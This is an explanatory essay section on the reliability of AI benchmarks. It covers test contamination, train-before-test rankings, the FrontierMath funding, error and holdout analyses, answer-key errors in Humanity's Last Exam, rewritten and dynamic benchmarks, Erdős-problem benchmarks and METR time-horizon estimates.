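Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proposes a way around the detection problem. In the essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues that a benchmark's lasting product is its ranking of models. In the 2010s, a model's accuracy on one image collection did not reliably predict its accuracy on another, but the order of the models stayed much the same. The order held even on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images that researchers designed to be as unlike the ImageNet benchmark as possible.

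In Hardt's view, language models broke this pattern because some were trained on more test-relevant material than others. A weaker model may have had more of this training than a stronger one. The remedy is to train every model on the same test-relevant material before comparing them.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) compared 53 models. At equal training compute, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. After all 53 were fine-tuned on the same practice questions, the gaps shrank to less than one point. Fine-tuning only half of the older models produced a similar gap between the two halves, and fine-tuning all of them removed it.

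Leaked answers were probably not the main cause of the newer models' lead. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no advantage under the usual format, in which the model never sees the options side by side. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues turned the same questions into MMLU-style multiple choice, newer models led by 11 to 12 points, apparently because they were better at that format.

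Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Preparing the models equally raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in the same order rose, on average, from about 76% to about 88%.

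This is strong evidence that uneven practice distorts comparisons, at least among open models with up to 14 billion weights. The method is harder to apply to the leading commercial models, because the tester must be able to train every model and have suitable practice questions. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for practice questions by using reinforcement learning at test time, and reports similarly consistent rankings on two mathematics benchmarks.

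Equal preparation does not reliably remove leaked answers either, because a model may retain them through the extra training. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, fine-tuning on MATH practice problems did make heavily contaminated models worse at predicting the test solutions, but those models were very small. A ranking also can't show whether any model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which governments often want to know, because all the ranked models could be below the threshold or above it.

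Quanta Magazine's October interview *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) introduces Hardt as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". This fits the essay, which calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and argues that they need a proper scientific basis.

### What developers and testers disclose

Much of this detection work would be unnecessary if those who publish scores also reported what they had done about contamination. Angulo and colleagues sampled 41 documents, including developers' reports on their models, benchmark papers and outside evaluations. Two coders who had not helped design the study took the first capability score in each document and looked for information about all five routes.

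None of the documents addressed all five. Among the 38 that the final figures cover, 5% fully reported their controls against direct contamination, and another 16% mentioned the subject without the required detail. None fully reported on source documents. Of the 21 documents describing tests during which the model could have found answers, one gave a full account. A document may include more detail about its later scores, which the coders did not examine.

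The percentages are rough, because the two coders often disagreed. Their agreement on each item ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. The lowest values are misleading, because nearly every document had no information about those routes, and agreeing on a near-universal answer raises the score very little. The disagreement was more serious for answers found during the test, where the coders gave the same verdict on only 55% of documents. Many of those disputes were about whether the model had any way of finding answers. Angulo and colleagues have since written an explicit rule for deciding this but have not yet tested it.

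## Private, refreshed and unsolved-problem tests

Because testers can rarely prove a leak afterwards, many benchmark makers try to prevent one. Some keep their questions secret, others replace them every few months, and a few have started asking questions that nobody can answer yet.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, is mostly private. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, according to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. A computer can check the answer to every problem. The first three tiers range from hard undergraduate and olympiad problems to questions that a doctoral student might explore early on. At the launch in November 2024, Epoch AI reported that existing models solved less than 2% of the problems.

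A month later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the contributing mathematicians had not known this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 original problems. OpenAI has the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement.

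Critics had good reason to worry, since OpenAI was reporting its own model's score on a test whose answers it had. Epoch AI replied that it should have been more open with contributors, and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future. It also pointed out that it can test any company's model and publish the results. But Epoch AI cannot share the problems without OpenAI's written permission, so other developers cannot study them as OpenAI can.

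Secrecy also makes the scores hard to interpret. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 28% on the supposedly hardest tier, barely below its average for the whole benchmark, probably because each tier contained a similar share of problems that turned out to be easy for AI. Someone who cannot read the problems cannot tell what kind of mathematics a rise to 60% would represent.

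Few people could check FrontierMath's problems for mistakes. OpenAI noticed more errors than it expected while testing its models, QbitAI reports, and Epoch AI then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page warned of fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count of 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350.

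Epoch AI had to correct or delete 19 of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier. If a correct solver would have failed all 19, it could have scored at most 62%. The corrections raised one model's Tier 4 score from 35% to 73%, so the original score was a poor measure of what the model could do. The ranking of models stayed similar, which fits Hardt's view that rankings can hold up even when flaws make the scores unreliable.

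Epoch AI added Tier 4 in July 2025, after models began to do well on the easier tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each condensed a few weeks of research into one checkable question. The best model at the time scored about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested on its website that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last remaining problem and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI had also called the tier saturated when it launched the model. Keeping the problems private did not prevent this, which is consistent with Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private tests saturate about as fast as public ones.

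"Every problem solved at least once" is a weaker claim than a perfect score because it pools all attempts by all models. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* explains that the share of problems solved at least once tends to grow with the number of attempts. The difference is small here because Astra alone scored about 98%.

A correct answer can also come from a shortcut. When GPT-5.4 Pro became the first model to solve one Tier 4 problem, it had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint, though the rules allow models to look up papers. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last problem to be solved, told QbitAI's readers that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, but that Astra's solution was close to his own.

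### What the held-out problems can show

The holdout provides a check on OpenAI's access. A model that has learned leaked solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. With 50 hidden and 250 visible solutions, and a model that solves a fraction s of the problems, luck alone produces a gap with a standard error of

SE(gap) = √( s(1 − s) × (1/50 + 1/250) )

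When s is 0.5, the standard error is 7.7 percentage points, so a gap must reach about 15 points, or 1.96 standard errors, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. A model that can solve half of the problems unaided would have to memorise around 75 of the 250 visible solutions for the expected gap to be that large.

Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports such a comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, from before the June corrections:

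| | Solutions OpenAI has | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Epoch AI considers neither gap statistically significant. On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction a leak would produce, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in six. On Tier 4 the gap is in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar result for the earlier GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them in the holdout.

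The Tier 4 comparison is also better designed. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the wording of every problem, including those in the holdout. It could in principle have had people solve them or write similar problems for training, which would have raised scores on the holdout and the other problems alike, leaving no gap between them. On Tier 4, Epoch AI withholds the holdout questions as well as their solutions. If models have now solved every Tier 4 problem, they have solved the ones OpenAI never received, so its access to the others cannot explain why the tier saturated.

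### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. Its 2,500 public questions cover subjects from classics to quantum physics. Specialists submitted the questions, and the organisers first tried each one on several leading models. Human reviewers generally saw only the questions that the models got wrong. The first published scores were below 10%, and by August 2025 the best had reached about 26%.

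This filter partly explains the low starting scores. It probably also explains many of the mistakes in the answer key, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong, and the question then passes the filter. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong answers in the key, and that the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter removes 760 sound questions and keeps 190, but it keeps nearly all of the faulty ones, so their share rises from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers then have to find the faulty questions in specialist subjects where few people can check an answer quickly.

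In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI systems for science, estimated that published research contradicted the answers to 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. The exam's makers reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health and put the figure at about 18%. Some of the disagreement is over questions that experts dispute. Even the lower figure would put the noise ceiling for those subjects near 82%.

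The latest recorded score is 46.9%, by Claude Opus 4.7. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports this as the best result by a model without tools such as web search. Opus 4.7 is older than Fable 5.2, so today's best models may well do better.

### Replacing and rewriting questions

A dynamic benchmark keeps adding new questions, on the assumption that existing ones will leak. LiveBench, which began in 2024, takes material from recent mathematics competitions, research papers and news articles, and replaces some of its questions regularly. It uses only questions with a definite answer, so a program can do the scoring. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared.

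When test problems have publication dates, testers can compare a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. Jain and colleagues, who built LiveCodeBench, found that a coding model from DeepSeek did much worse on problems that the practice site LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards than on older ones. The model had probably seen some of the older problems.

A model might also score lower on newer problems because they are harder. Testers can check this with a second model whose training cutoff falls before or after both sets of problems. If the first model scores 20 points lower on the newer set and the second scores 4 points lower, difficulty probably explains about 4 points of the first model's drop and contamination the other 16. The check is imperfect because developers often keep training a model after its stated cutoff, and some do not state one.

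Fresh questions can make models harder to compare. If a model solves half of 100 new problems, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so models with similar scores are hard to separate. Scores from different months come from different tests, so testers have to rerun older models on the new questions to compare them with newer models. New questions also do little to stop a model from relying on familiar patterns or finding answers during the test.

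Rewriting old questions takes less work than writing new ones. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025), Sun and colleagues audited 20 rewriting methods, using ten language models and five benchmarks. They compared each model's results, question by question, before and after training it on the original questions. A good rewrite needs, in their terms, both fidelity and contamination resistance. Fidelity means that a model that hasn't seen the original questions gets the same ones right and wrong after they are rewritten. Contamination resistance means that a model trained on the original questions gets the same results on the rewritten benchmark as it would have without that training.

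Rewriting a benchmark's questions can change what it measures without changing a model's total score. For example, a model could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly before the rewrite and a different 50 afterward.

None of the 20 methods resisted contamination significantly better than leaving the questions unchanged across all five benchmarks, and none was both resistant to contamination and faithful to the original questions. Contaminated models could still recognise lightly reworded questions, while heavier changes altered what the questions tested. This agrees with Singh's finding that almost all of the benefit of seeing a short answer remains after rewording. Rewritten questions are still useful for checking whether a model can handle small changes, but a developer cannot rely on them to repair a leaked benchmark.

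A May 2026 proposal would create test data that models cannot learn from, so that a leak would do no harm. Even if this works, it would not prevent derivative contamination from the source documents.

### Problems nobody has solved

Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak into training data. FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 conjectures that were all open in August 2026. Most come from Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician who posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones that seemed most interesting and difficult from 652 that were still open. He required that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

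Unsolved problems have no answer key, which makes answers hard to grade. The benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems therefore asks for objects that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a graph with certain properties. Some of these objects may not exist. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely 10% or more and probably below 40%, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

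FrontierMath Erdős requires a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A model can either prove or disprove a conjecture, so false conjectures are solvable too. The model works without internet access, and a separate program checks that it has proved the exact statement it was given. However, translating a proof into Lean can take more work than finding it, so a low score may understate a model's mathematical ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

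Adamczewski and Bloom report the first results in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture that Erdős first posed in 1931, but this did not count because it cost $405. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 problems in total, at a cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed.

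These are remarkable results for mathematics, but scores of two and zero are weak evidence that one model is better than the other. If two equally able models solved two problems between them, there would be an even chance that both solutions came from the same model. The repeated attempts are better evidence. Astra solved one of its two problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, so it was not just lucky.

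Solutions that companies announce themselves are even harder to compare, because outsiders seldom know how many problems the company tried, what it spent or how much people helped. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated results on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and that OpenAI solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. That means OpenAI fully solved about 6% of the problems attempted. It published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so another company could not rerun the exercise to see whether its own model does better.

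By 29 October, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No model that Epoch AI had evaluated by then had a training cutoff late enough to include the solutions, but future models will. Epoch AI plans to drop the problems solved before a model's cutoff and compare all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would remove both of Astra's solutions and lower its original score from two out of 68 to zero out of 51. The benchmark would remain uncontaminated, but it would lose the only results that had separated the models so far, and new models would face a harder test.

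### Why long tasks are getting harder to use

To estimate time horizons, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has people do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a task takes a person and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, this scale has no maximum.

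Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

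The time-horizon scale may have no maximum, but METR's hardest tasks limit what it can measure, because estimating where a model's success falls to 50% requires tasks that the model fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the older set, and the newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR could place the model's horizon only between 5 and 66 hours. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more as models approach this limit. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less.

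Adding longer tasks is the obvious solution, but a 27-hour task takes a skilled person more than three working days, and METR needs several people to try it. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not self-contained. People doing work of that length would normally ask colleagues questions or wait for feedback, which is hard to reproduce in a test. New tasks can also change the estimated trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR updated its task set in January.

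The time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI, too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with task length. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

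The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

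Work without a checkable answer is the hardest to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's update that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on such tasks too. Because a program cannot mark these tasks, METR has to rely on its experts' opinions, and other experts might have found one or two of the evaluations useful.
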